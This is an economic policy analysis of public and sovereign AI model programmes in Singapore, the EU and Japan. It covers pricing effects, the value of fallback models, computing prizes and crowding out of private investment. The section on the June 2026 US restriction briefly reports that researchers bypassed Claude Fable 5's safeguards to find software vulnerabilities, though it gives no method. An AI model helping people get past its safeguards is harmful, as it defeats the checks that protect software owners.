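AI Singapore trained a Gemma-based version of SEA-LION on Google's cloud service, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. For version 4.8, it used an NVIDIA model, NVIDIA training software and 32 NVIDIA chips. Alibaba provided technical support for the Qwen version and then advertised the result in *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). Singapore's taxpayers paid to make these companies' models work better in Tamil and Burmese. Developers who get used to a free Qwen model may later pay Alibaba to host a larger one.

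The base model's licence can also apply to the public version. AI Singapore prefers the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but warns that versions built on Llama may carry Meta's restrictions on commercial use.

Google still loses a sale when a firm uses a free SEA-LION model instead of paying for Google's closed Gemini models. OpenAI would lose sales in the same way, but without the benefit of having its own model spread through the region. A developer that adapts an existing model therefore competes more with the companies whose models it did not choose.

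The pricing formula used for Apertus, which sets the seller's best price at half the quality gap between the paid and free models, can show how much adaptation itself adds. Suppose the best paid model has quality 10 for speakers of some language, a free base model has quality 7, and adaptation raises it to 8. The free base alone lowers the seller's best price from 5 to 1.5, and adaptation lowers it further to 1. The public programme is responsible only for the last 0.5 of the reduction, and only if the seller can charge speakers of that language a separate price. If the seller also made the free base, it could protect its price by making the next free release weaker. AI Singapore's practice of switching base models is a good defence against this, as long as other companies keep releasing strong ones.

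Most governments are in a similar position. CNAS found that three fifths of the foreign base models in its index are American. Llama is the most common, and Mistral's models and Google's Gemma tie for second. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Qwen is in use in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, while the Chinese developer 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's national model.

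A public body that adapts existing AI models threatens private companies that do the same more than it threatens other private suppliers. Gordon (2026) reports in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* that Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Votee's founder regards governments as the most likely customers for such models. A free public model in Cantonese would take those customers, which would be a clearer case of crowding out than any effect SEA-LION could have on Google.

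### The access restriction of June 2026

CNAS says more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign providers. The United States gave them reason for that fear in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Until then, US export controls had mainly covered chips and other hardware (Martin, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner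 ban*, 2026).

Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but trained a new filter to block the technique. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers worldwide regained access to that model the next day.

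The episode proves that Washington can cut off foreign users of a commercial model within hours, but it is much weaker evidence that a national model would have helped them. Very few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5, which was three days old. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a ministry that lost Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which it had probably been using the week before. Any national model that existed at the time would have been a worse substitute.

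A broader order covering every model from American companies would be far more damaging, and buying from two American suppliers would not protect against it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

### What a fallback is worth

Weights that a government has already downloaded keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws. Let q be the yearly probability of a cutoff, L the loss it would cause with no fallback, and l the smaller loss with one. A fallback that costs C a year pays for itself if

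q(L − l) > C.

If a six-month cutoff would cost a government $200 million in delayed work and emergency purchases, and has a 5 percent chance of starting in any year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. The table compares four kinds of preparation, using assumed costs in millions of dollars. The last two columns add the yearly cost to the expected loss.

| Preparation | Yearly cost | Loss in a cutoff | Expected total at 5% | Expected total at 10% |
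|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Stored foreign open-weight model, with chips to run it | 3 | 80 | 7 | 11 |
| The same model adapted to local language and systems | 5 | 50 | 7.5 | 10 |
| National model trained from scratch | 20 | 80 | 24 | 28 |

Storing a copy of a foreign model provides most of the protection against a cutoff. Adapting that model costs another $2 million a year and saves a further $30 million if a cutoff happens, so it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of a cutoff is above 6.7 percent. Training a model from scratch is better than doing nothing only if that risk is above 16.7 percent, and in this example adapting a foreign model is better than training from scratch at any level of risk. A country could still have good reason to train from scratch if it needs documented training data, if existing models neglect its language, or if developers might stop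 releasing models for free.

The result depends heavily on how long a cutoff lasts. If losses grow in proportion to time, an 18-day cutoff would cost about $20 million, a tenth as much. At a 5 percent yearly risk, the expected loss is $1 million a year, less than the cost of the cheapest fallback in the table. Governments that consider the June 2026 cutoff typical should probably just keep contracts with several suppliers.

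If a ministry rents the chips for its stored model from an American cloud company, a dispute that cuts off the commercial service could also cut off the fallback. Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI could take over urgent government work in an emergency, which would be cheaper than keeping spare chips idle. Still, a country can't make much use of a fallback that nobody has tried. If staff already use an adapted model for translation or document search, they know its faults, and its everyday value covers part of the cost.

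The same fallback limits what a supplier can charge. Suppose a commercial service is worth $100 million a year to a government, while the fallback is worth $70 million and costs $10 million to run. Switching would give the government a net benefit of $60 million, so it will pay at most $40 million for the commercial service. With no alternative, it might pay up to $100 million. A Ukrainian ministry could use Syayvo this way when negotiating with OpenAI, but it could usually get the same leverage from a competing private offer. The national model adds bargaining power mainly when all the good private offers come from countries that might withdraw them together.

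## European Union: public computing time for an open model

The European Union is supporting its open model with computing time, whereas Japan gives cash to an industry-owned company. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offered one winner a year's use of public supercomputers, provided that it made the model it trained freely available. South Korea, by contrast, funded several teams at once.

### The contest and its winner

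The European Commission launched a contest to build an open AI model on 13 February 2026 with EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. The Commission wanted a model of at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The prize was up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026).

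Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) sets out the entry rules. A private company had to lead each bid, and the companies involved had to be established in the EU and under EU control. Universities could join as partners. Applicants needed expertise in all the official EU languages and a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, so probably only a handful of European companies could qualify. Applicants also had to comply with the EU's AI Act and publish the model's weights and architecture.

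On 19 June, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn that includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Domyn, formerly called iGenius, sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry. It had already developed models with 355 billion and 263 billion parameters, according to Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Its investors include G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, as Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*. The rule on EU control evidently allows foreign shareholders.

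The model must cover all 24 official EU languages. Uljan Sharka, Domyn's chief executive, has promised to train it from scratch and make it fully open and reproducible. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) says the model will be openly available but does not specify a licence or an owner. Under a typical open licence, the developers would keep the copyright and let everyone else use the model. Ownership would then matter most for later versions, which the owner could sell as closed products.

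In June, Sharka expected to release the model within a year. By late October, the plan was to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*. Domyn had by then released a 4-billion-parameter model, Domyn Edge, which it trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy.

### How much computing the prize contains

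The Commission expressed the prize as a share of capacity, so its size in GPU-hours has to be estimated. EuroHPC's four largest GPU systems are JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 chips, Leonardo with 13,800, LUMI in Finland with 11,900 and MareNostrum 5 in Spain with 4,500, for a total of about 54,200. Running for all 8,760 hours in a year, they would provide 475 million GPU-hours, and 2.5 percent of that is about 12 million. New machines would raise the figure. Maintenance could lower it, and the award could also be smaller because the Commission offered "up to" 2.5 percent.

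Apertus, the Swiss public model, provides a way to convert GPU-hours into training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The main run on the Swiss machine took about 6 million GPU-hours, at roughly 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. JUPITER uses the same type of chip. At that speed, EUROPA's 12 million GPU-hours would provide about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Leonardo's older chips would provide perhaps a third as many.

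The most expensive commercial training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The table uses an assumed cost of $400 million and the same rental price as for Apertus, $2 per GPU-hour.

| Training effort | Computing cost | GPU-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, main run | $12 million | 6 million | 0.6 × 10²⁵ |
| EUROPA, whole prize | $24 million | 12 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
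| Frontier run (assumed cost) | $400 million | 200 million | 20 × 10²⁵ |

The prize is therefore worth about twice the Apertus run and 6 percent of the frontier run. The gap with the frontier run is probably wider than that, because frontier developers have newer chips that do more work per dollar. EUROPA may also have to use some of the 12 million GPU-hours for experiments.

Even so, the prize is large enough to train a 500-billion-parameter model of the kind the Commission asked for. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token. If 40 billion were active, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the prize. Training a model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would take 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the prize.

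This makes the number of parameters a poor target for a contest. A team can reach 400 billion by adding parameters that the model seldom uses for any given token, without making the model much better. The extra parameters also make the model harder to run. At one byte each, 500 billion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so a user would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sharka says companies and governments will be able to run the model at no cost, but this can only mean that the licence will be free.

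Sharka also argues that Europe already has the computers it needs, because training a frontier model takes far less computing than serving hundreds of millions of chatbot users. That may be true of a single training run, but Anthropic spent more on training than on serving customers in 2025, largely because a developer has to keep experimenting to stay at the frontier.

### OpenEuroLLM's slower start

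The EU was already funding OpenEuroLLM, a different kind of project that began in early 2025. Jan Hajič, a linguist at Charles University in Prague, leads its group of 20 universities, companies and computing centres. The companies include Germany's Aleph Alpha Research and France's LightOn, and the project aims to cover 35 languages, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. The EU pays €20.6 million of the €37.4 million budget.

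The project had to secure its main supply of computing separately. In December 2025, it received 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers, according to AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) and a related notice. That is nearly as much as EUROPA's estimated prize, but it came ten months into the project. Hajič said in March 2026 that the final models would need more computing time.

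By then, OpenEuroLLM (2026) had released reference models with 2 billion parameters, which researchers use to compare languages and datasets. It had also trained a series of 2-billion-parameter models on 4 trillion tokens each to find the best mix of languages. Each run takes about 5 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of what the larger Apertus model needed. The project planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model and then a larger one.

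OpenEuroLLM's datasets may prove more useful than its models. MixtureVitae, which the project helped develop, contains text that anyone may use, even commercially. The project reports that MixtureVitae matches or beats strong datasets with less permissive terms, especially for mathematics and code. The partners have also produced synthetic training text for European languages that have too little of their own, partly by translating good English material. EUROPA, or any private developer, could train on both.

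A research consortium can be a sensible way to produce such shared materials, which no single company has much reason to pay for. It is less suited to producing one good model quickly, because 20 partners have their own research interests and the computers belong to several centres. The Grand Challenge avoids some of these problems by giving one company the lead and promising computing time with the award.

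### What a company gains by giving its model away

Domyn will have to release its model for free, but it can still sell related services. A bank, for example, needs someone to connect the model to its records, test it and take responsibility when it fails. Domyn already sells proprietary systems of this kind, and a well-known free model could bring in customers. Competitors could sell services based on the same model, though Domyn's engineers would know it best, at least at first. In the company's own announcement (Domyn, 2026), Sharka calls the expertise and infrastructure "even more important" than the model.

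A simple comparison shows which companies such a contest attracts. Suppose a company could train much the same model with or without the prize. With the prize, it saves computing costs C but gives up R, the extra profit from being the model's only seller. Its other costs and benefits are the same either way, so it prefers the prize if

C > R.

If C is $24 million, a company that expects to earn $10 million from exclusive sales would accept, while one that expects $100 million would keep its model closed. The contest therefore appeals most to companies whose models would sell poorly on their own. It could still succeed, because free Chinese models have reduced what any European company can earn from weights alone. But a company's willingness to enter is little evidence that it can reach the frontier.

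The same comparison helps identify crowding out. Domyn trained two very large models before it won the prize, and might have trained another anyway. In that case, the public computing time partly replaces money Domyn would have spent itself, and the EU's gain is openness and coverage of 24 languages. Domyn declined to disclose its funding, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the project the prize covers.

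Once it has the prize, Domyn also has some reason to save its best work for paying customers. The Commission can count parameters and languages, but it would struggle to find out whether the company had kept its best training examples for a paid version. Publishing the full data and code, as Sharka has promised, would make this harder to hide. The Commission could also release the computing time in stages, as the model passes independent tests.

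The Commission has tightened its terms since an earlier contest. Cineca's *Large AI Grand Challenge* offered 2 million GPU-hours per project and a cash prize of up to €250,000 to winners that chose the Leonardo supercomputer. Those winners could restrict their models to non-commercial use, or publish their research findings instead of a model, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

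The rule on EU control does not prevent a later foreign takeover. In 2024, the American chip maker AMD paid $665 million for Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used public European supercomputers. If a foreign company bought Domyn, Europeans could keep using any weights Domyn had already released, but the new owner would get the engineers and know-how.

### Whether EUROPA would undercut Mistral

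Mistral also releases open-weight models and sells services to European companies. EUROPA could affect Mistral's prices mainly among customers who insist on a European model, since other customers can already use stronger free models.

The formula from the Swiss case illustrates the possible effect. Suppose that, for such customers, Mistral's best paid model has quality 8 and its own free model has quality 6. Mistral's best price is then (8 − 6)/2 = 1. If EUROPA released a free model of quality 7, that price would fall to 0.5, and Mistral's revenue from these customers would also halve. The European public programme would then have put price pressure only on a European company, because these customers were not going to buy from OpenAI.

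Mistral could recover some of the loss by hosting EUROPA's model, adapting it or copying its methods. Much of its business with large companies also depends on engineering work, which a free download doesn't replace. In December 2026, Mistral joined Airbus, BMW and five other groups in a pledge to speed up joint AI projects, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

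Mistral has little consumer market share to lose. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) puts ChatGPT's share of the global consumer chatbot market at about 80 percent in July 2025, while Mistral's chatbot had less than 4 percent even in France.

Access to data could be a more serious problem for Mistral than the free model. Sharka was planning meetings with European heads of state in June and expected the first agreements for government data within weeks. If governments gave Domyn records that other developers could not get, they would favour one European company over the rest. They could avoid this by offering the same data to all European developers on the same terms.

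### Languages, law and capability

Covering 24 languages takes up training time that could have gone to mathematics or programming, and small languages such as Maltese and Estonian have so little text that developers must repeat some of it or generate more. The loss in other skills may be modest, because a model can apply much of what it learns in one language to another. OpenEuroLLM's experiments with different mixes of training data should help to measure it. A buyer in Tallinn could easily prefer a model with better Estonian, even if it scores slightly lower in programming.

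The AI Act also binds OpenAI and Google when they offer models in the EU, which reduces the handicap of legal compliance. But a publicly supported developer will probably be more cautious about copyright and other grey areas. MixtureVitae suggests that carefully licensed data need not make a model much worse, but OpenEuroLLM has so far worked mainly with small models. Apertus doesn't show whether the same is true at a larger scale, because its strict data rules explain only part of its quality gap.

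The AI Act could also affect how much of the prize EUROPA uses to train one model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess serious risks and report incidents, and it loses the open-model exemption from some documentation duties. Using the whole prize to train a single model would probably exceed this threshold, but the 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the example above would not. This gives the consortium a small legal reason to use less computing time on one model, though the extra duties are sensible for a model near the frontier.

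### An Airbus for AI

Tan, Jackson and colleagues think contests and research consortia are both too small. Their proposal, published by the Public AI network, would combine the efforts of Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Britain and other middle powers in a "Public AI Company".

Each country would choose a private developer, such as Mistral, or a public laboratory to take part. These organisations would together train the base models, share computers and sell access through a single service. Each would then adapt the models to its country's language and run them locally, much as national airlines fly aircraft that Airbus builds. The company would begin with about four laboratories and give no country a permanent quota of the work. Its founders would agree in advance on how to close it if it failed.

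Governments would be the most important early customers and could commit in advance to using the models in public services. Tan and colleagues also hope to attract open-source developers. They expect the company to compete by pooling what the countries now spend separately, and by training base models while many private firms are giving up that work.

That last argument has become less convincing because Moonshot and Z.ai have released strong open-weight models since August 2025, and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model in December 2026. A new public developer would therefore face more competitors than the proposal assumed.

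The budget is also vague on the most important points. A team of ten would spend three months and about 100,000 GPU-hours, worth $150,000, on a first product built from existing open models. This would use less than 1 percent of EUROPA's estimated prize. Tan and colleagues put the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion, but don't say how much each country would pay or what results would justify increasing spending from $150,000 to that amount. Starting small limits the losses if nobody wants the product, but it gives little support to their claim that the company would "immediately become a global contender".

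### A CERN for AI

Others would prefer to copy CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share the cost of particle physics. The most advanced such plan is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a joint research laboratory that combines public computing with private investment.

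EFAI will be a non-profit. Its private partners have committed about €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. The governments have not yet agreed what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*, so the division of control between them and the private partners could still change.

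The laboratory plans to study new designs for AI, such as models of the physical world. It has no obvious paying customers, but researchers and companies would use what it published. It aims to find a better method than the one frontier developers use now, and doing so could cost less than catching up with them. If it succeeded, however, OpenAI and Google could apply the same results with far more computing power. Open research of this kind could therefore speed up the AI race more than a weaker copy of existing models would.

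Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated news summary, puts EFAI's computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. If that is right, EFAI would receive about eight times EUROPA's prize every year, or roughly a fifth of the estimated capacity of EuroHPC's four largest machines. Unless governments add new computers, other researchers would lose much of that time. The EU has invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres in a €30 billion programme, but only about €1 billion had been committed by July 2026, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026).

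Tan and colleagues doubt that a CERN for AI would compete with private developers, because researchers have weak incentives to make a product and limited access to capital. This criticism is fair if the goal is to lower prices, but it matters less if the goal is to do research that companies neglect, as CERN does.

### What Airbus's entry shows

France and Germany set up Airbus around 1970 to compete with the American manufacturers Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, and Britain and Spain joined later. Public money helped Airbus cover the high fixed cost of designing aircraft, and airlines gained another supplier.

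The earlier quantity-competition example, with demand P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 10, shows why the number of incumbents matters. Suppose a government pays a new firm's fixed costs, and the firm then seeks profit like its rivals. With n firms in the market, the price is (100 + 10n)/(n + 1).

| Incumbents | Price before entry | Price after entry | Each incumbent's profit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
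| 1 | 55 | 40 | 2,025 / 900 |
| 2 | 40 | 32.5 | 900 / 506 |
| 5 | 25 | 22.9 | 225 / 165 |

Entry lowers the price by 15 against a monopolist but by only about 2 against five firms. Some of the gain may also be temporary. Suppose there are two incumbents, and each needs a profit of 600 to pay for its next product. Both could earn this before entry but not after. If one then left, the price would return to 40. Similarly, airlines were left with two large aircraft suppliers again when McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997. Airbus had prevented a monopoly, but its entry may have helped weaken McDonnell Douglas.

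The AI market already has more than two serious competitors, and some of them give their models away, whereas no aircraft maker gives away its planes. A late entrant in aircraft has time to recover its costs because a design can sell for decades, but a frontier model has only months to do so. A public company that took two years to catch up would have to pay for its next model almost as soon as it had released the first.

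## Japan: Noetra, a company owned by industry and funded by the state

Noetra is a new Japanese company that plans to build AI models for factories and robots. SoftBank, a large telecommunications company, led its creation with NEC, Sony and Honda. Each of the four owns more than 10 percent, according to The Nation's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. The Japanese government has offered up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, some 250 times the estimated value of the computing time the EU awarded to EUROPA.

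In July 2026, Noetra announced that it had 44 investors. The 42 it named include Japan's three largest banks, three steelmakers, the robot makers FANUC and Yaskawa, and several companies that develop their own AI models. Reports differ on whether Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, has left SoftBank. Stan (2026), in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, reports that he left for the job, while CFi.CN's *日本AI机器人Noetra* (2026) says he is still an executive there.

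### Payments and timetable

The money comes from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) through NEDO, a national research and development agency. METI promised 387.3 billion yen for fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. NEDO's rules for applicants, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), normally limit each proposal to 383.4 billion yen for that year, so METI's higher figure may include some of NEDO's own costs.

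Later payments depend on annual reviews. Outside experts will test the model that Noetra has supplied to Japanese developers, compare it with progress abroad, and judge whether the project should continue. NEDO can then raise, cut or stop the funding. There is no accepted test for this kind of AI, and NEDO will revise the targets every year. Revising them makes sense because the field changes quickly, but it also makes the reviews easier to pass.

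| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By March 2027 | First model, for reasoning and Japanese text |
| April 2027 | Construction of a computing centre begins |
| March 2028 | First NEDO contract ends |
| June 2028 | Computing centre opens |
| By March 2029 | Model that handles text, images, video and audio |
| By March 2031 | Model that understands physical space; project ends |

Noetra also plans to release an improved model every year, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). The timetable weakens the reviews. The first contract ends before the computing centre opens, so NEDO will have to decide whether to renew the contract before any model has been trained there. By then NEDO will probably have paid well over a third of the maximum, and stopping would leave a data centre unfinished.

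The centre, in Sakai, near Osaka, will have about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, according to yam News' *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026). Until it opens, Noetra will use computers run by Japanese providers. Running all year, the chips would provide about 240 million GPU-hours, some 20 times EUROPA's estimated prize, and each Rubin chip does far more work per hour than the older chips in Europe. The full 1 trillion yen is plenty for a developer that follows the frontier, but it would cover only about 45 days of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, which is too little for a frontier developer.

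### Who owns the computers and the models

Private shareholders own Noetra, but NEDO will own much of what the company buys and makes with public money. NEDO will own any equipment Noetra buys for the project that costs at least 500,000 yen (about $3,100) and lasts at least a year. This would include the chips, which public money will pay for, according to yam News. If Noetra rents computers from SoftBank instead, SoftBank will own them. SoftBank has said it will supply AI infrastructure, but the July announcement does not specify who will own the new centre. NEDO and Noetra still have to negotiate what happens to NEDO's equipment when the project ends.

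Japanese law often lets companies keep the rights to inventions they make under government contracts. NEDO has excluded Noetra's model from this rule because it wants many companies to use the model as shared infrastructure. NEDO's special contract terms, *AIロボット・フィジカル AIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業に関する特別約款(開発枠用)* (2026), require Noetra to hand over patents and the copyright in programs and databases free of charge. The usual rule still applies to a separate research track led by the national research institute AIST.

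NEDO wants Japanese companies that develop or use AI to have broad access to the trained weights. Its rules for applicants don't set a price for that access. Access will be subject to Japan's export-control law, according to yam News, so the model may not be open-weight in the usual sense. If thousands of Japanese companies receive the weights, it will be hard to stop copies from leaving the country.

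### Factories and robots instead of chatbots

Tamba argues that a factory could stop if a foreign government restricted the AI controlling its production line. The American order that shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 makes this easier to imagine, but a stored copy of a foreign open-weight model would also keep the line running.

Asia Times reports that Noetra does not aim to compete with OpenAI. Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, wants Japan to use the data it has accumulated in manufacturing, elderly care, disaster response and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant. Much of this data has never been on the internet, so an American developer with more chips cannot simply collect it. Noetra therefore has a better chance of matching commercial models in these fields than in programming or general conversation.

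It also faces different rivals, including Google and NVIDIA, which develop models for robots. NVIDIA, which supplies Noetra's chips, gives some of its models away. A robot maker such as FANUC could use Noetra's model to bargain with Google and NVIDIA. Japanese manufacturers also compete with Chinese ones to sell robots. Japan wants more than 30 percent of the world robot market by 2040, and 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by then, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). If Noetra has a discipline effect, it will affect what manufacturers pay for robot software, but probably not the price of a ChatGPT subscription.

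But Noetra's early models will overlap with general ones. METI and NEDO said in a February 2026 briefing that the initial goal was to match the open models that Japanese companies already use. These models are free, so matching them would put little pressure on prices. Noetra's first model will also overlap with Japanese language models, including some from its shareholders.

### Measuring how much investment is new

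Several of Noetra's shareholders were already spending money on AI models, so public money could replace some of that spending. A common measure of this is additionality, the rise in total spending divided by public money. If G is public money, and private spending is N without the scheme and W with it, then

additionality = (G + W − N)/G.

Suppose the government spends 1,000, and private spending would have been 300 without the scheme but is 200 with it. Total spending rises from 300 to 1,200, an increase of 900, so additionality is 0.9 and the scheme has crowded out 100 of private investment. A value above 1 would mean that public money had attracted extra private money.

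Additionality depends partly on how much companies have to contribute. Noetra has a commissioned contract, under which NEDO pays all the approved costs. METI also uses subsidies that require companies to pay part of the costs. Its programme for advanced telecommunications and chips offers subsidies of a half or two thirds, according to a METI budget document. The table compares these arrangements for a project that costs 1,000. In the last two rows, companies put all their AI spending into the project.

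| Arrangement | Public money | Private spending without scheme | Private spending with scheme | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State pays everything, companies cut their own work | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.9 |
| State pays everything, companies stop their own work | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 0.7 |
| State pays two thirds | 667 | 300 | 333 | 1.05 |
| State pays half | 500 | 300 | 500 | 1.4 |

Part-subsidies look better in this example only because it assumes that companies would still take part. Such subsidies would also test whether companies believe in the project, since few would pay half the cost of a model they did not expect to use.

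Spending figures can also exaggerate the increase in work. If 200 of the extra 900 in the first row went to higher pay for engineers who would have built AI models anyway, only 700 would fund new work. A project with high additionality can still produce a model that nobody wants.

### What the companies might have done anyway

Noetra's July announcement gives no total for the shareholders' investment, and nobody can observe what they would have spent without the scheme. Their earlier projects show that they would have spent something. SoftBank's integrated report (2025) described Sarashina mini, which the company had distilled from a larger model of its own, and a plan to combine several 70-billion-parameter models with different areas of expertise. NEC and Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company that also invested in Noetra, had both trained models from scratch.

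None of this suggests that any of them was about to build a 27,500-chip centre for a shared model. Noetra may exist only because of the subsidy. NEDO opened its call on 24 March 2026, and news of the company came out less than three weeks later, shortly before the deadline. The computing centre therefore probably depends heavily on the subsidy, while model design and training probably depend on it less.

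Engineers are the clearest case of possible crowding out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Noetra planned to hire about 100. Many will come on loan from its shareholders. Preferred Networks' *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026) says the company's chief executive, Daisuke Okanohara, will lead Noetra's model development. The engineer in charge of PLaMo, Preferred Networks' own language model, and others from the PLaMo team will also join Noetra.

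In June, Preferred Networks released a version of PLaMo that reportedly sold for less than half the price of comparable models from OpenAI and others. If these moves delay the next version, the public scheme will have weakened a private model that was already undercutting American companies. Preferred Networks could instead build the next PLaMo on Noetra's weights and save much of the training cost.

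NTT, which develops the tsuzumi language models, and Toyota are not among the 42 named investors. METI also supports other developers through the GENIAC programme. It chose 16 projects for help with computing (METI, *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026). It had earlier selected two robot-model projects and nine projects to prepare industrial data for AI (METI, *Selection of Nine R&D Themes*, 2026). Some of these developers may compete with Noetra for engineers and, at least until Noetra's own centre opens, for chips from the same Japanese providers.

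Finding customers could be harder still. A startup selling an AI model for factory robots would compete with a company that many of Japan's largest manufacturers partly own. Investors might therefore refuse to fund the startup.

### Whether the project needed public money

In NEDO's basic plan for the project, *「AI ロボット・フィジカル AI を見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画*, the government argues that a competitive model needs so many chips up front that private companies in Japan would struggle to pay for them alone. It adds that demand for a Japanese model depends heavily on events the companies can't control, such as foreign export restrictions. It also warns that relying on foreign models would let foreign developers determine how much electricity Japan's AI uses, a serious concern for a country that imports most of its energy.

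The cost argument is weak for these companies. If 44 investors split 1 trillion yen equally over five years, each would pay about $28 million a year, which Honda, Sony or a large bank could easily afford. SoftBank's parent company has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI.

A better argument is that each company would rather wait for the others to pay. A shared model could help thousands of Japanese companies, but those that paid for it would receive only a small part of the benefit. NEDO's insistence on broad access makes this problem worse, because companies that contribute nothing can still use the weights. Public money is a reasonable solution, but that does not mean the state should pay all the approved costs.

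Critics can point to Japan's mixed record with such alliances. The industry ministry's Fifth Generation Computer project (1982 to 1992) produced research but few commercial products. Asia Times says that "a great deal of skepticism might be in order" if Noetra were merely another combination of industry and bureaucracy. It cites the work of two other Japanese developers, Sakana AI and Preferred Networks, as grounds for optimism. By mid-July, however, both owned shares in Noetra, and Okanohara was leading its model development.

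NEDO required every bid to cover all parts of the work and chose only one, which favoured a large alliance. Pooling engineers avoids duplicated training runs, but if Noetra picks a poor design, Japan will have fewer independent teams trying other designs.

theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* sees Noetra as an investment in Japan's industrial base more than in a model. On this view, a mediocre model could still be worthwhile if it helped factories adopt AI. But the government could then have adapted a foreign open-weight model, as Singapore did, and spent more of the money on data and robots.

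### Shareholders who are also customers

No report mentions a government stake in Noetra, so private shareholders will control the company even though Japan's government will provide much of the money. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, invests directly in AI companies. Noetra's shareholders may want high prices to increase its profits, or low prices to make AI cheaper for their own factories.

A small example shows how. Suppose Noetra were the only seller of a robot model with demand Q = 100 − P and a unit cost of 10, and that its shareholders made up a fraction s of the buyers. They would want the price that maximised the company's profit plus their own surplus as buyers:

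P = (110 − 100s)/(2 − s).

The price would be 55 if none of the buyers were shareholders, 40 if half were, and 10, the same as the unit cost, if all were. Customer ownership can therefore push a private company towards the low price that a welfare-maximising public firm would choose.

Outsiders share in this benefit only if everyone pays the same price. If half the buyers are shareholders, they could raise their combined gain from 2,700 to 3,037.5 by charging themselves 10 and everyone else 55. Outsiders would then pay 15 more than under a single price.

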